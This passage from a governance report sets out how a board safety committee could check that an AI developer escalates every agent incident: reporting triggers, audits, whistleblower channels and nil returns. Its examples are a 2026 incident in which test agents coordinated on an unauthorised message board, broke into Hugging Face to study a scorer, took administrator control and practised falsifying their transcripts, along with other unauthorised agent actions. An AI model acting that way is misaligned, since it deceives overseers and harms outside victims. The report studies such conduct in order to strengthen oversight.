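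California's SB 53 weakens that defence somewhat, because a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework now breaks the law. If the framework required staff to report every escape to the committee, and directors knew that staff were not doing so, a lawsuit would look more like Marchand than SolarWinds.

The duty also works differently in a nonprofit. OpenAI's memorandum with California confirms that the Foundation's directors owe duties of loyalty and care under Delaware law, and these probably include some duty to stay informed. But the Foundation has no shareholders to sue them. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who the Delaware Department of Justice says are "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case. A lawsuit would therefore depend largely on the attorney general's office.

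In *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's side called Schizer as an expert witness on nonprofits. According to Piedmont Exedra, he was asked about a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. He answered that a board could not accept this. His answer assumed facts that Musk's lawyer still had to prove, and it concerned what directors should do after they find out about such conduct.

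Shareholders of a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI Group or Anthropic, can bring the same oversight claims as shareholders of an ordinary company. To argue that directors have balanced profit and public benefit badly, they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares. xAI began as a Nevada company, so Delaware's cases would not automatically bind its directors.

The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives directors a reason to set up a reporting system, but not necessarily one that works well. A court will ask whether they made a genuine effort. The committee itself has to check whether the system would have caught the alert of 27 June, which is a harder test.

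### Writing the reporting rule and meeting staff

The committee should first set its own written threshold for what staff must report. It could require notice within 24 hours whenever an agent reaches a system outside its sandbox, uses a password that nobody gave it, communicates with another run without permission, or interferes with a monitor. Staff who are unsure whether an event qualifies should report it and explain their doubt. The notice should go directly to the committee's secretary, with a copy to the executives, so that nobody has to approve it first. Only the committee should be able to change the rule.

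Under this rule, OpenAI's committee would have heard about the agents' message board by 28 June 2026, 13 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. The members might not have understood the message board's importance either, but Kolter or someone like him could have asked why the test was still running.

**Private meetings** let the committee hear from people without their managers in the room. New York Stock Exchange rules require audit committees to meet separately with internal auditors. A safety committee can do the same with the chief auditor, whose staff trace alerts and tickets through the company. The meeting should be on every agenda, because if the chief auditor has to ask for it, executives will know she has something to say.

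The committee should also meet a few on-call engineers each quarter and pick them from the rota, because a manager who chose them could leave out whoever handled an embarrassing alert. Schuett and colleagues also suggest that board members learn how a company works by acting as liaisons and attending particular teams' meetings. Christiano, for example, could sit in on a weekly review of alerts and hear about incidents before anyone had summarised them.

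Engineers may not speak freely, even in private. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in early October 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the committee and two other bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI replied that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Whichever account is right, engineers who have read the letter may be more careful about what they tell a director.

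The committee can reduce this fear by keeping no record of who said what. It can also check a year later whether the people it interviewed have lost pay, responsibilities or their jobs. Schuett and colleagues think a board could serve as a trusted contact for whistleblowers if employees know about it and at least one member has the relevant experience. They warn that a board could easily make things worse by handling a case badly.

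### Advisers and a budget

A committee that suspects an omission needs someone to investigate it. If the committee has to ask the executives for money to do this, it also has to tell them what it suspects. US law avoids this problem for the audit committees of listed companies by letting them hire their own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. OpenAI's shares were not listed as of autumn 2026, and its safety committee is not an audit committee, so the committee would need its own agreement to get the same right.

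The committee's budget should be large enough to pay for at least one serious investigation a year without further approval. The committee could then hire a security firm to search the logs, or a lawyer to advise on whether an incident had to be reported. These advisers should not also sell services to the executives, who could otherwise reward a mild report with more work.

### A list of incidents that staff did not escalate

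The committee normally sees only what staff decided to send, but it can also ask for **a list of the incidents staff considered and did not escalate**, with a line on each giving the date, what the agent did, who made the decision and why. The list should come straight from the ticketing system so nobody can edit it first.

In the hypothetical quarter, the list would have 560 lines, including the 30 downgraded tickets that the auditor read. She decided that nine of those 30 should have gone to the committee. If the members picked ten tickets at random from all 560, they would have about a 15% chance of choosing at least one of the nine, compared with almost 99% if they picked ten from the 30 downgraded tickets. Reading ten tickets at ten minutes each would take under two hours.

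The list should therefore show every change in severity. If it doesn't, the members will have trouble finding the tickets most worth reading. They should choose the tickets during the meeting and ask to see the original logs at once, which leaves little time for anyone to prepare an explanation.

### Questions that expose omissions

"Were there any serious incidents?" is a poor question, because an executive who thinks that an incident was minor can honestly answer no. Better questions ask for facts that the committee can check:

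- Which incidents did you discuss bringing to us, and who decided against it?
- When did the first employee notice this, and who knew on each day after that?
- What did you first learn from a customer, a journalist or another company?
- Which test runs had no monitoring last quarter?
- Has this happened before, even in a milder form?
- You fixed the server, but who or what broke into it?

The last question would have been useful on 5 July 2026, after the takeover of OpenAI's software store. A director who heard "we don't know yet" could have asked the company to find out before it resumed the hacking tests on 7 July.

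The committee should ask some of the same questions of the executives and, separately, of the chief auditor and the on-call staff. If an executive dates an incident to July and an engineer remembers it from May, the members have found a discrepancy to investigate without reading any logs. The secretary should record the questions and answers in the minutes, so that an executive who gives a false answer cannot easily claim later that nobody asked.

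### Can part-time members really check?

Part-time directors depend on managers for facts, so Schuett and colleagues think these directors need an independent ally inside the company. Reviewing a company's risk management takes so long that a part-time board might not be able to do it properly. They give the example of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers. The board had only two official meetings a year, and in 2022 nine of its eleven members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first.

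OpenAI's committee has the same difficulty. Kolter directs a university department, D'Angelo runs a company and Christiano has a government job. If five members each gave the committee two hours a week, they would have 130 hours a quarter between them. Reading the 560 tickets that staff did not escalate would take 93 of those hours, leaving only 37 to evaluate models, which is also their job.

One full-time analyst would have about 520 hours a quarter. She could read all 560 tickets, the 400 most severe closed alerts and a random sample of 299 others in about 210 hours, and spend the rest following up what she found. The members would then need to read only the doubtful cases, so they could remain part-time as long as the people who read the records for them work full-time.

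Access rights would achieve much less without staff to use them, because five busy committee members would probably open the alert log only once or twice. Hiring staff would not help much more if they had to ask the safety team for documents, because they would see only what the team chose to provide.

It is doubtful that OpenAI's committee has such staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the company "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's role. A year earlier, Nathan Calvin, who works for one of the groups behind the campaign, had told O'Brien that he was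 "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

Money should not be an obstacle, since the Foundation's stake in OpenAI is worth close to $200 billion. Keeping the staff independent is harder. Under the memorandum, the company can lend employees to the Foundation, but an engineer on loan may expect to return to the manager whose decisions she is checking. The Foundation should hire the committee's analysts itself and promise them jobs that do not depend on the company.

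With these arrangements, the members would no longer have to rely on executives to choose which incidents they heard about, but they would still rely on company staff to explain how the systems work and on the company's monitors to record what the agents did. The committee should also be able to call its own meetings at short notice. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board which can meet only when the company asks it to cannot respond properly to an emergency.

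## What can outside auditors, investigators and employees confirm that the company's own checks cannot?

Even a committee with its own analysts sees only what the company's systems recorded and what its staff are willing to explain. Outside investigators can check those records against other evidence, and an employee can describe an incident that nobody wrote down. Both can confirm less when the company limits what they can see or when speaking puts them at risk.

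### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study how its agents behaved during the Hugging Face attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's own. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

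OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI supplied more data several times when they asked. They couldn't question the research model that led the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

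They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so their main aim in breaking into Hugging Face was apparently to learn how the scorer worked, not to get the test's answers.

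In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent also practised falsifying its own transcript by making it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. METR found only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but they are still hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors saw. OpenAI and METR may be describing different records, and a reviewer who relies on transcripts would want to know which records each of them means.

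The investigators also checked whether they had all the relevant transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285, which it chose by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 more, some of them duplicates. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts included only a bit over 90% of it because many had gaps.

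This is the same tracing method an auditor would use on alerts, and it worked well. But it tested only whether the investigators had the whole record of one known attack. METR says it did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents.

METR reported that it could not rule out that agents had altered the message board, because they had gained administrator control over the system that held it by 19 July and OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model missed a large amount of data while preparing one early chart. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and once summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. METR did not catch the model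 lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

### Why the early warnings were left out

The investigation did not cover how OpenAI's staff handled the early warnings. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which includes the alert of 27 June but not the message board that a team saw in May. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they cooperated, and whether the test itself contributed. None of the questions covered what employees knew or whom they told. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation worked.

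Several OpenAI researchers told METR in interviews that the models involved had tended to build unauthorised message boards since at least May. The researchers may have learned this only in July, while the attack was under investigation. An investigator with a wider brief could have asked each of them when they first knew and whom they told.

OpenAI's other outside adviser, CrowdStrike, does not obviously fill this gap. In its statement of 21 July, updated on 29 July, OpenAI described CrowdStrike's work as validating OpenAI's understanding of what the models did in the two companies' networks and to third parties. OpenAI's own technical report contains almost no reasoning by its employees, as the commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains. Readers therefore know little about why on-call staff let the test continue in June.

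OpenAI also had considerable control over what METR could publish. METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI also limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

METR's hope that companies would invite investigators again was a less visible pressure. The investigators acknowledge that they were conscious of this while drafting and that it affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who needs a company's permission would find this pressure hard to ignore. One reader, commenting on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms".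 The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require this after severe incidents.

METR has itself called for deeper investigations that would trace an agent's misbehaviour to its training and assess the developer's planned fixes. It acknowledges that such investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

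An oversight body can commission the investigation itself without waiting for a law, so that the investigators must report to it. It can also have them answer an eighth question, about who noticed each warning, when they noticed it and whom they told. For that, the investigators would need tickets, on-call messages and interviews with the engineers concerned, as well as the agents' transcripts.

### Audits under Illinois and California law

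An annual audit could find incidents that nobody outside the company has heard of, if the auditor looks for them, whereas an investigation follows an incident that is already public.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither California nor New York has such a requirement, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), explains that the auditor checks compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section. An auditor could therefore do everything the law requires without checking whether the developer had reported every such incident.

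A more ambitious auditor could address the question indirectly. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must comply with it. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail. She could test whether those controls work by reassessing a sample of closed alerts. But she could instead read the incident procedure, interview the executive responsible and conclude that the developer has "substantially complied". The law calls for generally accepted auditing standards, which leaves auditors a lot of discretion in a field where they have so little practice.

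Even an ambitious auditor would look for incidents that meet the legal definition. Illinois's definition is nearly the same as California's, so the Hugging Face break-in might not count.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the audit provisions do not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

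The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for her work. The developer can, however, require her to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions may be sensible for a model's weights, but they would make it very difficult to match thousands of alerts against an escalation register.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The audit provisions do not require the developer to give the report to its own board. A safety committee should therefore arrange to receive the full version directly from the auditor, and ask the auditor in advance to check whether incident reporting is complete. The law sets only a minimum, so a company can buy a wider audit.

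California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 establishes how outside verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the aim of SB 813 as assessing the risks that AI systems pose. That differs from checking a company's incident records. An assessor who checked incident reporting under state law would be applying the narrow definition in SB 53. The registry may be more useful to an oversight body, because it should make a qualified auditor easier to find.

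An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required third-party audits of whether companies followed their own safety plans, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed in 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The White House accord of the same month, between the US government and AI developers, provides for an external auditor. Both arrangements raise the same questions as the Illinois audit: whether the job includes looking for unreported incidents, who can dismiss the person doing it, and who reads the result first.

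An evaluator already working inside a company can raise questions sooner than one who arrives after an incident. METR's team arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, more than two weeks after the break-in. An evaluator reading the alert queue on 27 June could have asked that day why agents were exchanging messages, and told the board's safety committee if the answer was poor. But an evaluator whose contract covers only tests of new models might never open the queue.

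Outside evaluators must also be free to report concerns. Legislators cut protection for them from SB 53 at the last minute, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. A non-disclosure agreement can therefore stop an evaluator from going to a regulator, or even to the company's own board. The oversight body can remove the barrier to the board by insisting that every evaluator's contract allows direct contact with the body's members.

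### Which employees California protects

Employees often know about an incident before any auditor could. Whether they can safely tell anyone depends on who they are and what they want to report. The table shows whom SB 53 and California's older whistleblower law protect, and for which reports, based on the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

| Who wants to speak | "The company did not report a critical safety incident" | "This is a catastrophic danger, though it breaks no law" |
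|---|---|---|
| An employee responsible for critical safety incidents | Protected | Protected |
| Any other employee | Protected | Not protected |
| A contractor | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |

Critics say SB 53 protects too few whistleblowers. The Public Press reports that early drafts covered contractors, board members and every employee. The final amendments in September 2025 narrowed the new protections to employees in safety roles, a change that The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, called "concerning". The Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect any employee or contractor who reports any safety hazard. Tracy Rosenberg of the group Oakland Privacy said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a danger could cause harm on the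 scale the law requires.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, replied that protecting too many people would make it more likely that some would use the protection unfairly against companies, which also worry about their trade secrets. Senator Scott Wiener said the bill broke new ground by protecting people who report unsafe practices that break no law. The Public Press pointed out that other industries have had such protection for years.

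Under California's older whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact according to FindLaw's text of the law, any employee can report a violation, including a failure to report a critical safety incident. The critics are therefore partly wrong about employees when it comes to omitted escalations, but their criticism about contractors is stronger. According to the Institute for Law & AI, AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. These contractors may be the first to see an agent escape.

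The bigger problem for employees is that most incidents an oversight body would want to hear about are not violations. If the law did not require OpenAI to report the message board, an engineer who told the attorney general about it was not reporting a breach of a reporting duty. But if a developer promised in its published framework that staff would report every escape to its board, any employee would have legal protection when reporting that the developer had broken that promise.

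The penalty for punishing a whistleblower is small, at up to $10,000 per violation. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat. Once an employee in a safety role shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

### Internal channels that reach directors

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reports of catastrophic danger or violations of the law. The company must give monthly updates to the person who made the report. At least every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report. Illinois's law requires a similar channel.

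Directors therefore have a legal right to some information that did not come through the incident system. At OpenAI, Kolter should receive it too, since he gets whatever the company's board regularly receives. But three months is a long time to wait. If an engineer had used the channel on 28 June 2026 to report the message board, the company could have waited until September to tell the directors.

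The executives also read each report, except any executive accused in it. Only a handful of people may have worked on the alert of 27 June, so a detailed anonymous report about it would suggest that one of them wrote it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause to believe it. If she is identified and her reasons prove weak, she may have no claim.

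OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy offers an anonymous Integrity Line, which the company's compliance team runs. The policy applies to contractors as well as employees and allows them to go to outside authorities without telling the company first.

The policy has different procedures for misconduct and AI safety concerns. Someone who reports misconduct can expect an acknowledgement within two business days, an investigator, and normally an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and tries to establish whether the right people made the decision with enough information. Under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation and has no deadline.

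An omitted escalation could easily end up on the weaker track, because the policy counts a breach of OpenAI's own AI safety rules as misconduct only if it was intentional. A tired engineer who closes the wrong alert by mistake would not meet that test. The compliance team's question would still be a good one in such a case, since the leaders who handled the July incident lacked information that their colleagues had. But the team can decide that the right people were already involved and take the concern no further. It passes a concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee only "as appropriate".

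The committee can depend less on that decision by asking the compliance team for every safety concern it receives, including those the team resolved itself. The team can leave out names.

Employees should also be able to reach an outside member of the committee directly, through an inbox that nobody at the company can read. The committee could have an outside law firm receive the messages and remove details that would identify the sender. Some messages would be complaints about pay or misunderstandings, and the firm could sort those out.

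### What an employee's report can prove

An engineer might send the committee the number of a ticket in which she recorded that an agent had escaped. The committee's secretary can then find the ticket in the company's system and check it against the reporting rule and the committee's papers. If the rule covered the escape and the papers do not mention it, the committee has proof that the company did not escalate it as required. The committee does not need to assess the engineer's motives or reliability, because the ticket and the papers are enough.

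The committee learns much less if nobody writes to it. In the hypothetical quarter, the auditor decided that nine downgraded tickets should have gone to the committee. Suppose three employees knew about each one, and each of them had a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The probability that the committee would hear nothing about any of the nine is

0.98²⁷ ≈ 58%

If the chance were 20%, the probability of silence would fall to about 0.2%, and silence would be strong evidence that the nine omissions had not happened. But the committee does not know whether the chance is 2% or 20%, and it may change quickly. Employees who see a colleague lose her job after raising a concern may all stop reporting at once.

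Employees also have to know when an incident has not been reported. An engineer who opened a ticket may assume that her manager told the committee, and if the company keeps its incident reports confidential, she has no way to check. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 gives companies a reason to tell staff when they report an incident, because this avoids mistaken complaints to the attorney general. An oversight body can inform staff too, by showing them the ticket number of every incident it has received. Anyone who worked on an incident could then see whether it had arrived, and the list would reveal little to anyone else.

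### Incidents that outsiders found first

Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI knew who was responsible. On 29 July 2026, it published an account of the attack that included lines of code and evidence from its own systems. Forlini found this account more technical than the report OpenAI published four weeks later. Such records are valuable because the developer's staff cannot edit them and did not choose what went into them.

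Outsiders were also the first to report the wiki that OpenAI's agents took over, the RubyGems intrusion, Google's May incident and Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions during the UK AI Security Institute's test.

Whenever an outsider reveals an incident, a safety committee should record whether it already knew about the incident. It should not count an incident as already known if staff reported it only because an outsider had called. If outsiders revealed five reportable incidents in a year and the committee already knew about three, its best estimate from those cases is that 60% of incidents reach it. With only five cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%, so the estimate is useful mainly as a warning when it is very low.

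The estimate will probably be too high, because outsiders find the incidents that are easiest to notice. A well-protected company may notice an intruder that the owner of a neglected website might miss. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the victims of Claude's break-ins, and neither had noticed them. When an agent breaks a limit without leaving the developer's network, there is no outside victim to complain.

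Outsiders also need somewhere to send what they find. In Illinois, members of the public can report incidents to the state, but the agency and the attorney general are required to review only reports from developers. An oversight body could publish its own contact address for victims and researchers, so that a message like "your agents are in our servers" reaches its members the same day it reaches the company.

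## What would a complete verification procedure look like?

No published standard describes how an AI developer can check that its incident reports are complete. The closest official document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary advice from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It covers reporting to affected parties, the government and the public, but not to a company's own oversight body. NIST, the standards agency, is still planning further guidance on incident response and logging, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

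The procedure below therefore combines methods from auditing, securities law, medicine, airport security and AI developers' own practice. Nobody appears to have tested this combination. The procedure is designed for a large developer whose oversight body is a board committee with outside members.

### Before the quarter: written triggers

The committee first writes down the facts that make an incident reportable. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security advisory firm IANS similarly advised companies to decide in advance when unexpected agent behaviour becomes an incident, with clear thresholds for unauthorised access, scanning and use of credentials.

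NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, and they define near misses separately. This is a useful starting point because it does not require an injury. But the word "significant" requires on-call staff to make the same kind of judgement that went wrong at OpenAI on 27 June. The definition also excludes rule-breaking by people and agents that an outside attacker has tricked into misbehaving. The committee could instead start with the four triggers already suggested for its reporting rule: an agent leaves its sandbox, uses a password that nobody gave it, communicates with another run without permission, or interferes with a monitor. The sandbox trigger should also cover failed attempts. To fill the gaps in the agencies' definition, the committee could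 add a fifth trigger for an outsider taking control of an agent and a sixth for staff skipping a required safety review.

The committee should try its draft on known cases. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. This case meets the first trigger, though an engineer might dismiss it as a glitch. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India meets the last trigger.

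### During the quarter: automatic notices

When an alert matches a trigger, software pages the on-call staff and at the same time sends a copy to an analyst who works for the committee. No manager has to approve the notice. Staff can add an explanation or mark it as a false alarm, but they cannot withdraw it. An employee who sees something the monitors missed can send the same kind of notice by hand.

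Developers already have much of the technology this procedure needs. In September 2026, a model reached the internet during training, OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Adding an oversight body as a recipient of such alerts should be technically easy. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the company's safety decisions "may be reviewed" with its internal safety group and overseen by the board's committee, which does not guarantee that any particular alert reaches the committee.

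Suppose 500 of the 12,000 alerts in the invented quarter match a trigger, including the 400 severe ones that staff closed without a ticket. The analyst receives five or six a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes her 83 hours over the quarter, and she forwards the confirmed incidents to the members within a day.

She should also see a random sample of the alerts that match no trigger. In OpenAI's monitoring system, the cheapest monitor passes suspicious activity on for closer review, and the system adds a random 5% of the activity that this monitor did not flag, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. A random 5% of the other 11,500 alerts would be 575, which would take another 96 hours to read.

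A broken connection looks the same to the analyst as a week without incidents, so the software should send her a test notice every day. If a notice does not arrive, she phones the company.

### After the quarter: incident lists and nil returns

Within a week of the quarter's end, each team that runs or monitors agents sends the committee either a list of its incidents or a nil return, which states that it had none. A named person signs it. If the company has 25 such teams, and 14 send lists, ten send nil returns and one sends nothing, the committee knows which team to call.

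American companies have long experience with signed statements of this kind. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify its quarterly and annual reports. The SEC's implementing rule, *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*, also requires them to certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, regularly evaluate those controls, and have made certain disclosures to the auditors and the board's audit committee.

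Two executives cannot know everything that happens in a large company. Many executives therefore ask the managers below them to sign statements, called sub-certifications, about their own areas. Compliance Week notes that the Act does not require them.

The evidence that sub-certifications work is mixed. In *Subcertification and Relationship Quality*, Vance (2010) ran an experiment on whether requiring one changed how much effort subordinates put into producing an accurate accounting estimate. The requirement increased effort among people who had a poor relationship with their manager but reduced it among those who had a good one, perhaps because the second group took it as a sign of distrust.

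Lowe, Pope and Samuels (2015), in *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery*, found a more worrying effect. Participants considered a case in which an employee knew that a superior had committed fraud. If the superior had also signed a statement that there was no fraud, participants felt less personal responsibility to report it and were less willing to do so. The experiment measured intentions, and real employees may behave differently. But an engineer whose manager has signed a false nil return might likewise feel that reporting the incident is no longer her responsibility.

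Signatures from subordinates can also make the people at the top less careful. Stephen Poss, a lawyer quoted by Compliance Week, complained that some executives think a "stack of subcertifications" is all they need before they sign. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* warns that it may be unclear who is ultimately responsible.

The committee should therefore not treat a nil return as evidence that nothing happened. Its value is that it makes a specific claim, which an auditor can test, and names someone who has to answer for it. A manager who signs only "I know of no incidents" has a reason not to look for any, so the return should describe the search:

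> Between 1 July and 30 September my team ran 212 agent tests, nine of them without full monitoring. On 2 October I searched our tickets and chat channel for the committee's six triggers and found nothing reportable, though I am unsure about ticket 8214, which I attach.

To counter the effect that Lowe and colleagues found, the signer should show the return to the whole team. Any member could then send a correction to the committee's secretary without telling the signer. It is unclear how much this would help.

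### Weeks two to eight: internal audit and the outside reviewer

Internal audit then tests the record. Auditors trace alerts and tickets to the escalation register, reread a sample of those that staff closed, and check some of the teams' reports of no incidents against the teams' records. A separate team searches the transcripts without seeing the register. Testers will already have planted incidents during the quarter.

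An outside reviewer then repeats part of the auditors' work. She should choose which part only after the auditors have finished, so that they cannot take special care over it. She rereads some of the same tickets without seeing the auditors' verdicts, and runs at least one search of her own. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the three US agencies also advise developers to have independent auditors assess their monitoring and incident detection.

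She can also replay an old incident. According to Business Today, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack with its new monitors running, and the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. OpenAI ran this test itself, but an outside reviewer could repeat it and follow the alert to the committee's analyst.

The committee receives the auditors' report and the reviewer's report on the same day, with managers' replies and a list of every point on which they disagree.

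| Check | Who performs it | Records needed | Omissions it can find | Omissions it cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic notices | Software and the committee's analyst | Live alerts | Alerts that staff closed or managers would have held back | Incidents that raised no alert |
| Incident lists and nil returns | A named person in each team | The team's tickets and messages | Incidents that staff saw but no monitor flagged | Incidents the signer did not recognise or chose to hide |
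| Tracing | Internal audit | Alerts, tickets, escalation register | Recorded incidents with no matching report | Incidents without an alert or ticket |
| Rereading downgraded tickets | Internal audit | Tickets and their edit histories | Serious incidents that someone rated too low | Incidents for which nobody opened a ticket |
| Second search | A team that has not seen the register | Transcripts and network logs | Incidents that monitors and staff missed | Incidents in runs that left no logs |
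| Planted incidents | Testers outside the escalation route | Descriptions fixed in advance | None directly, but it shows where the route breaks | Kinds of incident that nobody thought to plant |
| Log check | The committee's analyst | Hash codes and an independent list of runs | Incidents hidden by altered or missing logs | Events that the system recorded falsely from the start |
| Outside repeat | Outside reviewer | A selection of the same records | Omissions that the auditors misjudged | Incidents missing from all those records |
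| Direct contact | Employees, victims and researchers | Whatever they saw or kept | Incidents that managers hid | Incidents that nobody noticed or dared to report |

### Decision rules and the invented quarter

Staff escalated 40 incidents in the invented quarter. The second search found 18 more that they should have escalated, and the auditors found nine among the downgraded tickets. If three incidents appear in both groups, the company has 24 known omissions.

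Before it sees any results, the committee should decide how it will respond to each kind of finding. Otherwise it may be tempted to choose limits that the quarter's results meet. The limits in this table are examples.

| Finding | Action | Result in the invented quarter |
|---|---|---|
| An omitted incident whose cause nobody has fixed | Halt the work concerned | In a hacking test, an agent entered another company's server through a gap that is still open. The committee halts all tests in that environment |
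| An omitted incident that may meet a legal definition | Lawyers decide within 24 hours whether the company must report it to a regulator | The same incident. The company also tells the server's owner |
| Two or more omissions with the same cause | Look-back review covering the past year | Test managers lowered the ratings on seven of the nine tickets. Auditors reread every ticket that test managers downgraded in the past year |
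| Any error in a random sample | Wider sample | Auditors tested four of the ten nil returns and found one wrong. They check the other six and find two more |
| A team sends no return | Auditors read all its tickets | This applies to one team |
| 15 or fewer of 20 planted incidents arrive | Repair the route and test it again | 18 arrived, so no action |

The 24 incidents already included those missing from the three false nil returns. A sample of four nil returns would have missed all three false ones about 17% of the time, so with only ten nil returns, the auditors might as well check them all.

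The rule for planted incidents can also give the wrong answer. A route that delivered 90% of clear incidents would fail the test in about 4% of quarters, and one that delivered only 70% would pass in about 24%. Combining results from several quarters would reduce both errors, provided the company had not changed the route during that time.

The lawyers cannot wait for the committee's next meeting, because some legal deadlines are as short as 72 hours. The law may also be unclear. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI notified European authorities about the Hugging Face attack, which California considered below its own threshold. When a case is doubtful, the company should tell the regulator and explain the doubt. American developers may soon have another recipient for their reports. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said in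 October that they must disclose incidents immediately, and it has put an official in charge of designing the process.

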